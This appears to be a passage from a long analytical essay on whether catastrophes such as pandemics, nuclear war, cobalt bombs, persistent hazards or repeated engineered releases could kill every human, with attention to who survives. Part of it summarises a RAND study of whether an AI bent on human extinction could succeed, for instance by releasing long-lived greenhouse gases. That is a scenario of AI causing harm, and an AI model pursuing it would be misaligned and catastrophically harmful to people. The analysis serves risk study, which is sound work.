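Some people meet hundreds of others in a week and some meet almost nobody, and this variation increases the number who escape. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, an epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. This result depends on the choice of average and can reverse if the populations are matched in another way. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) finds that a larger share of people with almost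 no susceptibility always makes the epidemic smaller, whatever the link between how easily people catch the disease and how readily they pass it on.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that *R* is about 10 and that 1% of people have a tenth of everyone else's exposure. About 37% of that small group escape infection. That is nearly 30 million people, about eighty times the total for a uniform population. Complete isolation protects people at any value of *R*. If one person in 10,000 stayed away from everyone else until the last cases were over, that would add 800,000 survivors. As with the hidden groups in the earlier model, average exposure is a poor guide to who survives.

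People also change what they do when others start dying. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 American states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. One model kept transmission constant, while the other three let it fall as deaths rose. Each of the three fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant model underestimated *R* and overestimated total infections. They also proved that, within their class of models, ignoring changes in behaviour overstates total infections for any fixed *R*. How much caution would help in a far worse pandemic depends on whether people notice the danger in time.

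Equipment that protects against airborne infection could also help people survive a pandemic. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that if it cost $10 and lasted twenty years in storage, a government could protect each person for about 50 cents a year.

### What disease has done to other species

There are few clear cases of disease wiping out a wild animal species, even though wild animals have no medicine or quarantine and should be easier to wipe out than people. McCallum and colleagues cite a count in which infectious disease contributed to 31 of 833 known animal and plant extinctions between 1500 and 2008, or 3.7%. They think such figures are too low, because pathogens are hard to detect, the evidence tends to disappear with the species, and other causes are easier to see. They attribute more than 70 extinctions to one amphibian skin fungus, over twice the total in that count. The fungus persists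 in more tolerant animals while vulnerable species die out.

There is much less evidence for mammals. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, found only one study that met their standards for naming disease as the main cause of a mammal's extinction, and both had co-written it. It concerns the two native rat species of Christmas Island, a 135-square-kilometre island in the Indian Ocean.

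The native rats were abundant in 1887. In 1899 black rats came ashore from a ship. Within a few years people saw sick native rats crawling along the footpaths, and nobody reported a live one after 1905. H. E. Durham, a parasitologist who worked on the island, suspected that fleas had carried a trypanosome (a single-celled blood parasite) from the black rats to the native ones.

A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA. They found it in six, but in none of the three native rats collected before 1899. This fits Durham's theory, but the sample is very small. The three early specimens belonged to one native species and all the later native specimens to the other, so neither species can be compared before and after 1899. Only two of the six infected animals were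 native rats, and the study's two laboratories both confirmed the result for just one of them. No one can now test how deadly the parasite was to the native rats, because they are extinct.

Disease is a better explanation than the main rival, which is that the black rats ate the native rats or took their food, but the case for disease is circumstantial. Wyatt and colleagues point out that black rats share eight of the Marshall Islands with another species of rat, and in some cases have probably done so for centuries. Christmas Island's native shrew, which a rat parasite would probably not have infected, was still alive in 1985.

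If disease did kill the rats, they were unusually vulnerable to it. Long isolation had probably left them with little resistance, and neither species lived anywhere else, so one outbreak could reach all of them. Black rats usually survive this parasite, so they could go on carrying it while the native rats dwindled. MacPhee and Greenwood explain that a very deadly disease normally dies down once the remaining hosts are scattered or immune, but that a carrier species can start it again year after year, until only 50 to 500 animals remain and chance events can kill the rest. They consider extinction in a single outbreak conceivable only under the most extreme conditions. Humans also catch diseases from other animals, so a carrier species could reinfect us too, but we do not all live on one small island.

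Single peoples have suffered losses nearly as severe. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives examples from North America, where European diseases, often several at once, reached people with no immunity. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. A worldwide loss of 98% would leave 160 million people.

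### Nuclear war as a one-time attack

Planners of a nuclear war choose their targets in advance, mostly military bases, missile sites, industry and cities. This requires a great deal of information, but planners gather it before the attack rather than by observing who survives. A government that held back some warheads could strike the survivors later, if it still had a working command, a way to find them and a reason to attack.

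In 2023 the world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from more than 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s. No war plan would spread them evenly over the Earth's land, but if they were spread that way, each would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometres, a circle about 60 kilometres in radius. Blast and fire from a typical warhead kill most people only within several kilometres, so even then the blasts and fires would miss most of the land.

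Fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions near the ground, travels much further but weakens quickly. According to a civil-defence rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. Wind and rain would also spread the dust unevenly. Many people downwind would die, while places far from any target, particularly in the southern hemisphere, would receive much less fallout.

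The greatest danger to people far from the fighting is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities might rise too high for rain to wash it out, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. In 2019, Reisner and colleagues had predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate. Researchers disagree about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and they can't run a full-scale experiment to find out.

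The dispute has limited bearing on whether humanity would go extinct. Five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, and a famine that killed 99% of humanity would still leave 80 million. Cold and darkness would damage food production more in some places than in others, and some survivors could fish or live on stored food until the sky cleared. Mainly for these reasons, most analysts expect some people to survive. Their confidence is reasonable, although nuclear winter would strike many groups of survivors at the same time and leave the world less able to cope with the next disaster.

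### Could an engineered disease escape these limits?

The animal record covers only natural diseases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that there are good reasons to doubt that a disease could end humanity. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and keep ahead of detection and treatment. Evolution may also work against it, because diseases that harm their hosts more severely often spread less well. But they argue that biotechnology might overcome that trade-off. Although no existing disease is extreme in every dangerous respect, each extreme occurs in at least one disease.

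*Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise argues that natural selection does not favour the most destructive possible virus, whereas a person who wanted to cause harm could aim for one. 80,000 Hours finds it difficult to place an upper limit on the result. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on evolution to keep diseases mild. It answers the point about isolation less well, because even an engineered disease cannot infect someone who meets no carrier if it passes only from person to person.

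Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give several estimates, which they call initial guesses. People at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. A calculation based on the risks of laboratory research put the yearly chance of extinction between about 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks and wars gave about 1 in 700,000 a year for terrorism and 1 in 2 million for war. Averaged over the years to 2100, the conference estimate is more than a hundred times the highest of the others.

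These numbers are not evidence about survivors, because both calculations assume a value for the quantity in dispute, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call *e*. The laboratory calculation assumes that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe as somewhat arbitrary. The extrapolation assumes that one in ten of the attacks or biological wars that killed more than five billion people would eventually cause extinction.

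David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that even these estimates have little credible support. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) is mainly an attack on the philosopher Toby Ord's much higher estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century. Thorstad points to a thousand-page report on the risks of such research, commissioned by the United States government, in which the highest modelled death toll was 80 million, or 1% of humanity. The report did not mention existential risk. He also quotes a specialist's judgement that twenty years of Soviet work had not produced a biological weapon that could change the outcome of even a battle.

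Millett and Snyder-Beattie also disagree with Thorstad about motives. They say Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but Thorstad says the research record shows the cult had no such aim. Thorstad adds that a group's wish to kill everyone would not show that biotechnology could give it the means.

Thorstad remarked in a post that nobody expects 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. One commenter replied that the relevant comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier. Another pointed out that techniques available in 2085 may be dangerous even though nobody can have evidence about them yet. Both objections are fair, and they limit what Thorstad can claim. A reassuring record so far cannot rule out a future weapon, though missing evidence does not justify odds of 1 in 30 either. Thorstad shows that the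 high estimates are poorly defended but does not show that the risk is tiny.

More recent surveys have not settled the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if AI language models reached certain abilities. These forecasts provide almost no evidence about extinction, because 100,000 deaths is only about one person in 80,000.

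*We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* (2026) criticises this survey and two others. Only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts invited to the 2025 study took part. Another relied on 12 graduate students, in a sample chosen largely from people already worried about existential risk. The third had 13 respondents, who were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens but slightly more concerned about natural ones. We can't tell from these surveys what most virologists think.

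### What secrecy does to the debate

Thorstad complains that it was hard to get believers in the risk to say directly what the threat is. One reason is that biosecurity specialists often withhold details that might help an attacker, which they call information hazards. They do this even in forecasting. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament meant to let 169 forecasters with different views try to persuade one another. The organisers kept the question of extinction from pathogens out of the main event because of information hazards, and asked it in a separate survey.

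80,000 Hours reports that the tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction from biological causes ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, depending on the group of forecasters. Open argument might have narrowed this gap, or at least shown what caused it.

Secrecy can distort the public debate in either direction. Sceptics may win too easily because they are answering a weaker case than the one specialists make in private. Believers can ask outsiders to trust reasons they can't check, which protects bad arguments as well as good ones. Specialists' silence is poor evidence that a route to extinction exists, since a responsible specialist would also withhold details of a weapon that could kill a hundred million people but not everyone. One commenter on the 2026 post called the information-hazard argument weak and regretted how little good analysis is public.

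Informed people's conclusions are more useful, even when those people cannot give all their reasons. For example, Snyder-Beattie, who helped write the 2017 paper, now has doubts about direct extinction from biological threats, though this is only one person's judgement.

In the discussion below *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, one participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology at about 1 in 10 million, because a significant number of people would survive unless the disease made the Earth's surface unlivable for a long time. Another participant replied that an organism able to spread through the environment might do that, and that avoiding other people would not protect anyone from it.

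## Can a hazard that stays in the environment do without searching?

People who wait out a catastrophe in a shelter or a submarine have to come out when their food runs low. A hazard that is still deadly then can kll them even if nobody learned where they were. If such a hazard is possible, premise 2 of the argument about survivors is too strong, because a weapon released once could kill people who had escaped it at first.

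### Szilard's bomb

The best-known example is a thought experiment. On 26 February 1950, less than a month after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed the weapon on American radio. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the conversation. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, pointed out that hydrogen bombs would create radioactive carbon in the air that would last about five thousand years, and that enough bombs might make life impossible.

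Leo Szilard, another physicist from the wartime project, replied that this would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs. He was more worried about a bomb deliberately altered to produce a radioactive element lasting about five years. The element would rise into the air and, over the following years, settle as deadly dust over the whole Earth. In a note to the printed text he mentioned radioactive cobalt, and people came to call the idea the cobalt bomb. Szilard was warning against such a weapon, and there is no firm evidence that anyone has built one.

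Harrison Brown, a chemist on the programme, concluded that it would be easier to kill everyone in the world than to kill only some of them, which he called ironical. Szilard agreed. Nobody could count on the wind to drop the dust on one country and spare the next, but a weapon meant for everybody would not need aiming. For a pursuer, killing everyone is harder than killing some, because the last few people are the hardest to reach.

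Szilard also explained why a government might want a weapon that would kill its own people. A country about to lose a war could threaten to use it, and its enemies might not dare to assume it was bluffing. If the threat failed, extinction could follow without anyone having wanted it.

### Intensity against duration

Szilard's choice of about five years matters because a given amount of a radioactive substance cannot be both very intense and very long-lasting. Each atom decays only once. The *half-life* is the time in which half the atoms decay, and *N* atoms with a half-life of *T* decay at a rate of about 0.69 *N*/*T*. If the half-life were a thousand times longer, the same number of atoms would emit radiation a thousand times weaker, and most of them would decay long after everyone alive today would have died anyway.

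The table compares equal numbers of atoms of three substances with different half-lives, and assumes for simplicity that every decay does the same harm. The middle substance's initial radiation is set to 1. Ninety days is roughly how long a submarine can stay underwater, and five years is the longest stay Beckstead found in the designs of private shelters.

| Half-life | At the start | After 90 days | After 5 years | After 53 years |
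|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 240 | 0.1 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 5.27 years (cobalt) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 years | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The substance with an eight-day half-life is by far the most dangerous at first, but a submarine crew could wait for most of it to decay, and little would be left by the time dust from the upper air reached the ground. The substance with a five-thousand-year half-life would outlast any shelter, but its radiation would start a thousand times weaker than cobalt's. People leaving a shelter after five years would meet about half of cobalt's original radiation, while ordinary fallout would be far weaker by then.

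How long people would have to wait depends on how heavily the dust fell. If the radiation starts at *L* times a level people could live with, it reaches that level after 5.27 × log₂ *L* years. That is about 18 years if *L* is ten, 53 years if it is a thousand and 105 years if it is a million. Each doubling of the dust adds only one half-life, or 5.27 years, so even enormously increasing the weapon's size would not keep the Earth deadly for millennia.

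The same formula shows how much uneven fallout would help survivors. Suppose the average place starts at a thousand times the tolerable level, but one valley receives a hundredth of the average amount of dust. People could live in the valley after 18 years, compared with 53 years in the average place. A valley that received a thousandth of the average would be tolerable from the start. Humanity might survive with only one such valley if it was large enough to farm.

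People could also spend most of the day in a shelter and the rest outside. If the shelter blocked the radiation completely and they went out for two hours a day, they would receive a twelfth of the full dose, which would shorten the wait by about 19 years. They might scrape contaminated soil off a small field, too. But two hours a day is very little time for growing food, and crops could take up some of the contamination left in the ground.

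### Would it have killed everyone?

Szilard thought it could, if the dust settled over the whole Earth. Albert Einstein had already warned that a successful hydrogen bomb would put poisoning the atmosphere, and thus ending all life, "within the range of technical possibilities". A footnote in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), the printed pamphlet of the broadcast, quotes his warning.

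Other physicists were unconvinced, and Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported objections from some of them within days. They said that a radioactive cloud would thin out until it was almost harmless if it spread across a continent, that winds were too changeable to carry it reliably, and that nobody knew how much continued radiation would kill a person. They accepted that enough bombs might make the entire atmosphere more radioactive, but thought that killing everyone this way would take an improbably large amount of material. Robert Bacher, who had led part of the work at Los Alamos, wrote in Engineering and Science's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that some public statements about the bomb described things that were physically possible but too improbable to deserve serious consideration for the moment.

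The objection about changeable winds works well against a plan to poison one country but is weaker against a plan to poison the world, for the reason Brown gave. The amount of material is a matter of cost, and a determined government might pay it. A stronger objection to Szilard's calculation is that it assumes, as his own note shows, that the dust is spread uniformly over the Earth's surface, while real fallout comes down unevenly.

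James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, took a position between the two sides. According to the newspaper report *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he believed that a bomb might come close to killing everyone in the world, but doubted that it could eradicate humanity "to the last man". He also believed that making it would take so much effort that there was no immediate danger of anyone doing so. His assessment seems the most reasonable from the time. Long-lasting dust would make most present-day shelters useless, but there would still be a real chance that some people, somewhere, received too little of it to die.

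The broadcast also started an early argument about information hazards. David Lilienthal, who had recently retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the four scientists were spreading panic and had offered ideas that the Russians might not have thought of. Szilard replied, in a letter reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that if a house is really on fire, one should not keep it secret for fear of scaring the occupants. Openness let other specialists test an alarming claim in public almost at once, which rarely happens with claims about engineered pandemics, though Lilienthal had a point about the danger of giving people ideas.

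### A fungus that outlasts its victims

A living hazard can renew itself, unlike radioactive dust, which only decays. The amphibian chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders, is a clear example. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019) estimated that over half a century the fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct, and called this the greatest recorded loss of biodiversity from a disease. The worst-affected species were large frogs and toads with small ranges in wet parts of the Americas and Australia.

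Tolerant amphibians keep the disease going while vulnerable ones die, as black rats may have kept a disease going on Christmas Island. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers had found at least one infected animal in 1,375 of the 2,525 species they tested. That is well over twice the number of species in which Scheele and colleagues found a decline. Amphibians across much of Africa carry the fungus, but nobody had reported a large-scale decline caused by the disease there when *Dramatic Declines of Montane Frogs in a Central African Biodiversity Hotspot* appeared.

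Suppose a frog species vulnerable to the fungus shares a stream with a tolerant species. The vulnerable frogs catch the fungus from each other and from the tolerant frogs. As the vulnerable frogs die, they infect each other less, and if they lived alone the outbreak would fade. But the tolerant frogs remain as numerous as before and keep shedding the fungus into the water, so each surviving vulnerable frog faces much the same risk. If, to use invented numbers, this shrinks the vulnerable population by 30% a year after allowing for births, ten thousand frogs will be down to one in about 26 years. The fungus kills that last frog without searching for it, because the frog cannot leave a place where the fungus is always present.

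Field studies show both rapid decline and lasting infection. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* tracked the mountain chicken, a large Caribbean frog, before, during and after the disease outbreak. The frog lost more than 85% of its population on Dominica in under 18 months and nearly disappeared from Montserrat. In Queensland, at least 14 species died out or declined sharply along undisturbed mountain streams, and *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* found that the fungus was still present among the remaining frogs. Scheele and colleagues report that only 12% of the species that declined worldwide show signs of recovery, while 39% are still declining.

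In a 2020 reply, Lambert and colleagues disputed the figure of 501 species, arguing that the data and methods behind it were deficient and that nobody yet knew which species the disease had harmed or how many. Scheele and colleagues answered that their critics had looked at the evidence too narrowly, and stood by the total. For many species, scientists have had to work out the cause afterwards, because the declines peaked in the 1980s and they identified the fungus only in the late 1990s. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* describes how researchers at first argued over whether some of the losses were just natural fluctuations. The dispute casts doubt on the count but much less on the mechanism, which researchers observed on Dominica.

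Even if the estimate is right, the fungus is mixed evidence that a persistent hazard could drive humans extinct. It has reached most of the world and stayed for decades, yet the 90 species presumed extinct are only about 1% of the more than 8,400 described species. Persistence and wide coverage were enough to kill off some species with small ranges and little resistance. Humans have a very large range and can find out what is killing them and avoid it.

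Some frogs survive in refuges. Keepers can clear the fungus from a captive collection fairly easily, as *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark* explains, but they cannot treat a whole forest, so a frog that is safe in a tank may have no safe place to go back to. A captive population preserved a representative sample of the genetic diversity of Montserrat's mountain chicken frogs. But refuges can also fail, and *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program* describes an outbreak among animals being bred to save the species. Unlike the last humans, captive frogs also have keepers who are immune to the disease, can walk about outside, and bring them food.

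A similar hazard for humans would need to live in other animals, in plants or in the soil. The main proposed example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, arguing that they would probably resist natural predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. If so, they might spread through the environment and cause deadly infections almost anywhere, and because they would reproduce, people in a shelter could not count on outlasting them. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought at the time that doing so would take at least another decade, so it inferred the risks from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and immune systems.

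### A climate with nowhere left to go

A change in the climate could avoid the problem of uneven coverage. In a 1960 book, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, listed three technical ways to end the world: changing the climate drastically, burning everything and killing all living things with radioactivity. A 1962 article in Popular Science's *Three Ways To End Life On Earth, According To 1962* dismissed the climate route as pure science fiction but took the other two more seriously.

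More than sixty years later, another RAND project came close to reversing that judgement. The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, and examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They thought nuclear weapons would most likely fail to cause extinction, partly because the world's warheads could not contaminate all its farmland.

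The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not be enough either, because people could move as far as the poles to find somewhere bearable. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that enough of them could heat the Earth until no habitable environment was left.

A long-lived greenhouse gas would reach more places than Szilard's dust, because a gas that stays in the air for centuries mixes through the whole atmosphere and leaves no valley clean. Some places would still be cooler than others, but the threat is that even the coolest would be too hot to survive in. This habitat risk would kill even the uncontacted peoples and island farmers who have the best chance of surviving a pandemic. Overheating caused by an AI's own industry would do the same, even if the AI had no interest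 in killing anyone.

Deliberate warming would be a weak form of attack in one respect, because it would be slow. An epidemic can cross the world in months, but the oceans delay warming, and people who saw it coming could try to stop the emissions, cool the planet or prepare shelters. Vermeer stresses that the attack would be immensely hard to carry out and could not happen by accident. He also says that an AI would have to keep going without human help after society had begun to collapse, because full extinction would require follow-up actions, though he does not specify them. But if an uninhabitable climate would kill everyone exposed to it, follow-up would matter only for people who had found a way to shelter from it.

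### Sealed and self-sufficient refuges

To kill everyone without searching, a persistent hazard must cover every place where people could live, remain harmful enough in each to kill people or prevent them from feeding themselves, and last longer than anyone can stay away from it. The last condition is easy to meet against existing shelters, because few hold more than a year of food. Covering every place is harder, because a hazard that covers 99.9% of the inhabited world may still leave millions of people in the rest.

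A persistent hazard also changes which survivors are safest. Uncontacted peoples and farming islanders are self-sufficient, but they breathe outside air and eat what grows in the open. A pandemic or a nuclear war might spare many of them, but a long-lasting poison would kill them first. People in bunkers and submarines can shut out the air, but they depend on stored food and would die as it ran out. Survival would require a sealed refuge that was self-sufficient or had enough stores to last as long as the danger.

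Building such a refuge would be difficult. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra think that refuges could operate without help from the surface, but there is little practical experience of this. In 1991 eight people entered Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for a two-year stay, and its managers had to add oxygen before the end. A stay of 53 years would span about two generations, so the occupants would need to have children and train them to run the machinery, and the group would have to be large enough to avoid serious inbreeding. If the surface were too hot, the occupants would also have more trouble getting rid of heat from their bodies and equipment.

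If a refuge could produce its own food and air, its occupants could stay until something broke that they could not repair. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of such a failure is 1% a year for each refuge and that refuges fail independently. The chance that a refuge lasts *D* years is then 0.99 to the power of *D*.

| How long the hazard lasts | Chance that one refuge outlasts it | Chance that at least one of ten does |
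|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 95% | almost certain |
| 53 years | 59% | 99.99% |
| 200 years | 13% | 76% |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

At least one of ten such refuges would probably outlast a hazard that lasted for decades, such as Szilard's dust, but ten would be nearly useless against one that lasted for a thousand years. The result for 53 years depends heavily on the refuges failing independently. If all ten shared a design with a hidden fault, the chance that any survived might be close to the 59% for a single one. The table also leaves out anything the occupants might do besides wait. In a thousand years they might build new refuges faster than the old ones broke down, or learn to clean up an area outside. A hazard that nobody was directing would not change in response.

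## Do several pathogens or repeated releases amount to pursuit?

People who survive one pandemic might still die in the next. An attacker who could not find the survivors might therefore release many pathogens, together or one after another, and rely on each to kill some of the people the others had missed. If that worked, fire-and-forget weapons could reach everyone without anyone having to search for survivors.

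### Thirty-three pandemics

Turchin, Green and Denkenberger, in *Artificial Multipandemic as the Most Plausible and Dangerous Global Catastrophic Risk*, make the strongest case that it would work. They use the word *multipandemic* for many deadly pandemics running at the same time. In their model the world has 10 billion people, and each pandemic has a 50% chance of killing any given person, whatever the other pandemics do. After *M* pandemics, the expected number of survivors is

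10,000,000,000 × (½)ᴹ

If each pandemic halved the population, 33 pandemics would reduce 10 billion people to an average of about one survivor. There would still be roughly a two in three chance that somebody was alive. Getting that chance below 5% would take 38 pandemics.

Turchin and colleagues think far fewer pandemics would be enough. They put the minimum for recovery at about 100 fertile people living in one place, but survivors picked at random would be scattered and often unfit to start again. They therefore set the threshold at around 10,000 survivors, most of whom would die in the chaos that followed. Twenty pandemics would leave about that many. Rodriguez's threshold is similar.

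The number of pandemics needed to kill nearly everyone depends heavily on how deadly each one is. If each killed 90% of the people still alive, seven would leave a thousand survivors. If each killed 1%, a hundred would leave about 3.7 billion, and a thousand would still leave 430,000.

The argument's great strength is that no single pathogen has to kill almost everyone. Most reasons for expecting survivors after a pandemic apply to a single disease, which may run short of people to infect or reach people who resist it. Twenty moderately lethal pathogens seem to overcome these limits. Turchin and colleagues call their model a best case because it ignores that one infection can make another deadlier. But the model also leaves out the main reason people might survive all twenty.

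### People who escape every time

The model assumes that the pandemics are independent, so someone who has escaped 32 of them has the same 50% chance of escaping the next as everyone had of escaping the first. This is hard to believe, because a person who had escaped 32 pandemics would probably live where diseases rarely arrive, be unusually careful, or resist infection well. Any of these would also help in the thirty-third.

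Suppose that 0.01% of people live where no carrier ever comes, and that everyone else faces the same 50% risk as before. A million people then survive however many pandemics there are, because further releases kill only people who are exposed. This is the simplest case of correlated survival.

This matters even if nobody is completely out of reach. If each person has a fixed chance of surviving any one pandemic, and these chances are spread evenly across the population from 0 to 100%, the average chance is 50%. The first pandemic then kills half of humanity, as in the original model. But it kills mostly the more vulnerable people, so the second kills only a third of those who remain, the third kills a quarter, and after *M* pandemics the share still alive is 1/(*M* + 1).

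| Pandemics | Survivors if everyone has a 50% chance each time | Survivors if 0.01% are also out of reach | Survivors if chances are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10.8 million | 909 million |
| 20 | 9,500 | 1 million | 476 million |
| 33 | 1 | 1 million | 294 million |
| 100 | none | 1 million | 99 million |

If people's chances of escaping were spread evenly, it would take about a million pandemics, instead of twenty, to leave 10,000 people. This spread is invented, but it implies a correlation of one third between one pandemic and the next, which is within the range that Dyson and colleagues found between rounds of mass drug administration. Who escapes a disease may be more or less predictable than who misses a pill, and nobody can measure this for pathogens that do not yet exist.

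The 0.01% figure is also a guess. The best-known refuges hold far fewer than a million people, so most of the million would have to be ordinary people in remote places who managed to close themselves off. If only one person in a million were out of reach, the number who always survived would be 10,000, which might be too few. Turchin and colleagues list islands and uneven settlement among the factors that would make a multipandemic less dangerous, but leave them out of the equation.

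Correlated survival also affects where the survivors are. In the original model, twenty pandemics leave a city of a million people with one inhabitant on average, who may never meet another survivor. An island that no disease reaches keeps its families, boats and gardens. A thousand people there have much better prospects than a thousand survivors scattered at random around the world.

(Correlation between different groups in one attack endangers the survivors. Correlation between attacks, with the same groups escaping each time, works in their favour.)

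### All at once, on a schedule, or by feedback

The equation gives the same result whether 33 pandemics strike in one year or over a century, although the timing would matter a good deal in practice.

Simultaneous releases would leave little time to develop treatments and would overwhelm whatever hospitals were still working. But if people carry the diseases, a single precaution, such as closing the only road into a valley, protects against thirty-three of them as well as it does against one. The epidemics would also interfere with each other because, as Turchin and colleagues point out, several may depend on the same people to spread them. They accept that this severely limits how many could run at once, but still think that twenty or more might. They also estimate that a pandemic typically lasts one to three years. A community that could feed itself for that long might wait out the whole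 attack.

Releases on a fixed schedule would be harder to wait out. Thirty-three releases at three-year intervals would take 96 years, far longer than any existing shelter's stores would last. But survivors would learn between attacks, and the schedule would not adjust to what they had learned. Suppose the first release kills half of humanity and better precautions cut the death rate by a tenth each time, so that the second kills 45% of those remaining, the third 40.5%, and so on. Even if the releases went on forever, about 28 million of the original 10 billion people would never be killed. Survivors could also lose knowledge, for example if everyone who knew how to make a vaccine died in the second attack.

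Long gaps would also give the population time to recover. At the pre-industrial growth rate that Rodriguez uses, a population that lost half its members every 72 years would stay about the same size. In a three-year gap it would grow by only about 3%, so births would do little to offset frequent attacks.

Releases resemble pursuit only when feedback guides them, and how closely depends on the quality of the information. An attacker who has only a count of survivors can tell that the last attack fell short, and might try something different, but can't tell where anyone is. To raise the contact rate for the best-hidden groups, the attacker needs to know where they are or what has been protecting them, and must then find a way to overcome that protection.

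Whoever aims a pathogen does the searching. The pathogen itself spreads among the people it reaches in the same way whether or not anyone chose them. Someone who located an isolated village and made sure a disease arrived there would be a pursuer using the disease as a weapon, as another might use a rifle. The AI in AI 2027 is a pursuer in the same sense. If repeated releases killed the last survivors because someone had aimed the releases at them, that would be an example of pursuit and could not show that pursuit was unnecessary.

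Pathogens evolve without human help, and natural selection is a kind of feedback, but it favours strains that spread. Killing someone who would never have passed a strain on does not help that strain spread, so there is no reason to expect selection to steer a pathogen towards the last village it has not reached.

### Leaks, reopenings and damage

A defender of the multipandemic argument could reply that almost nobody is completely cut off. A fishing boat might drift ashore, or a relative might come home. With enough releases, even rare contacts like these would eventually bring in an infection.

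This is right in principle, and the contact-rate model gives the same result. How much it matters depends on how likely each release is to reach an isolated group. Suppose that a million isolated people live in 1,000 groups of 1,000, that each release has a small, independent chance of reaching any given group, and that a disease that reaches a group kills everyone in it.

| Chance that one release reaches a group | Groups left after 33 releases | Groups left after 100 releases |
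|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 968 | 905 |
| 1% | 718 | 366 |
| 10% | 31 | almost certainly none |

At a 1% chance per release, the 33 releases that killed nearly everyone in the original model would miss most of these groups. At 10%, they would leave about 31,000 people alive, which is within the range where Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. So the reply works for poorly isolated groups, but it works for well-hidden ones only if the attacker can make hundreds of releases. The table also overstates the deaths, because few diseases would kill everyone in every group they reached.

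Refuges that have to reopen are a more serious problem. Some communities might stay open in quiet times and close when they heard of an outbreak. If a community closed in time nine times out of ten, and every failure was fatal, it would have about a 3% chance of surviving 33 releases. Self-sufficient groups avoid this risk because they never need to open. An attacker could also watch for refuges to reopen and time the next release accordingly, but that would again be feedback.

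The last reply is that each attack would leave society weaker. Medicines would run out, governments might fall, and a disease that a rich country could have contained in the first year might spread unchecked in the tenth. This damage could be decisive if few survivors remain. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out later from hunger, bad weather or ordinary disease, the 31 groups in the last row of the table would have about a 73% chance of all dying out. For the 718 groups in the row above, the chance would be about 1 in 1,400.

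But the same damage would make it harder for a disease to travel. People carry pandemics across the world, and after the first few there would be no flights, little shipping and much more suspicion of strangers. Each further release would have to spread through a sparser, more broken network of contacts. A weakened society would probably make things worse for people who were still connected to one another, but it might make those who were already isolated safer, provided they could do without what they used to import.

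### Seventy-five years of viruses against rabbits

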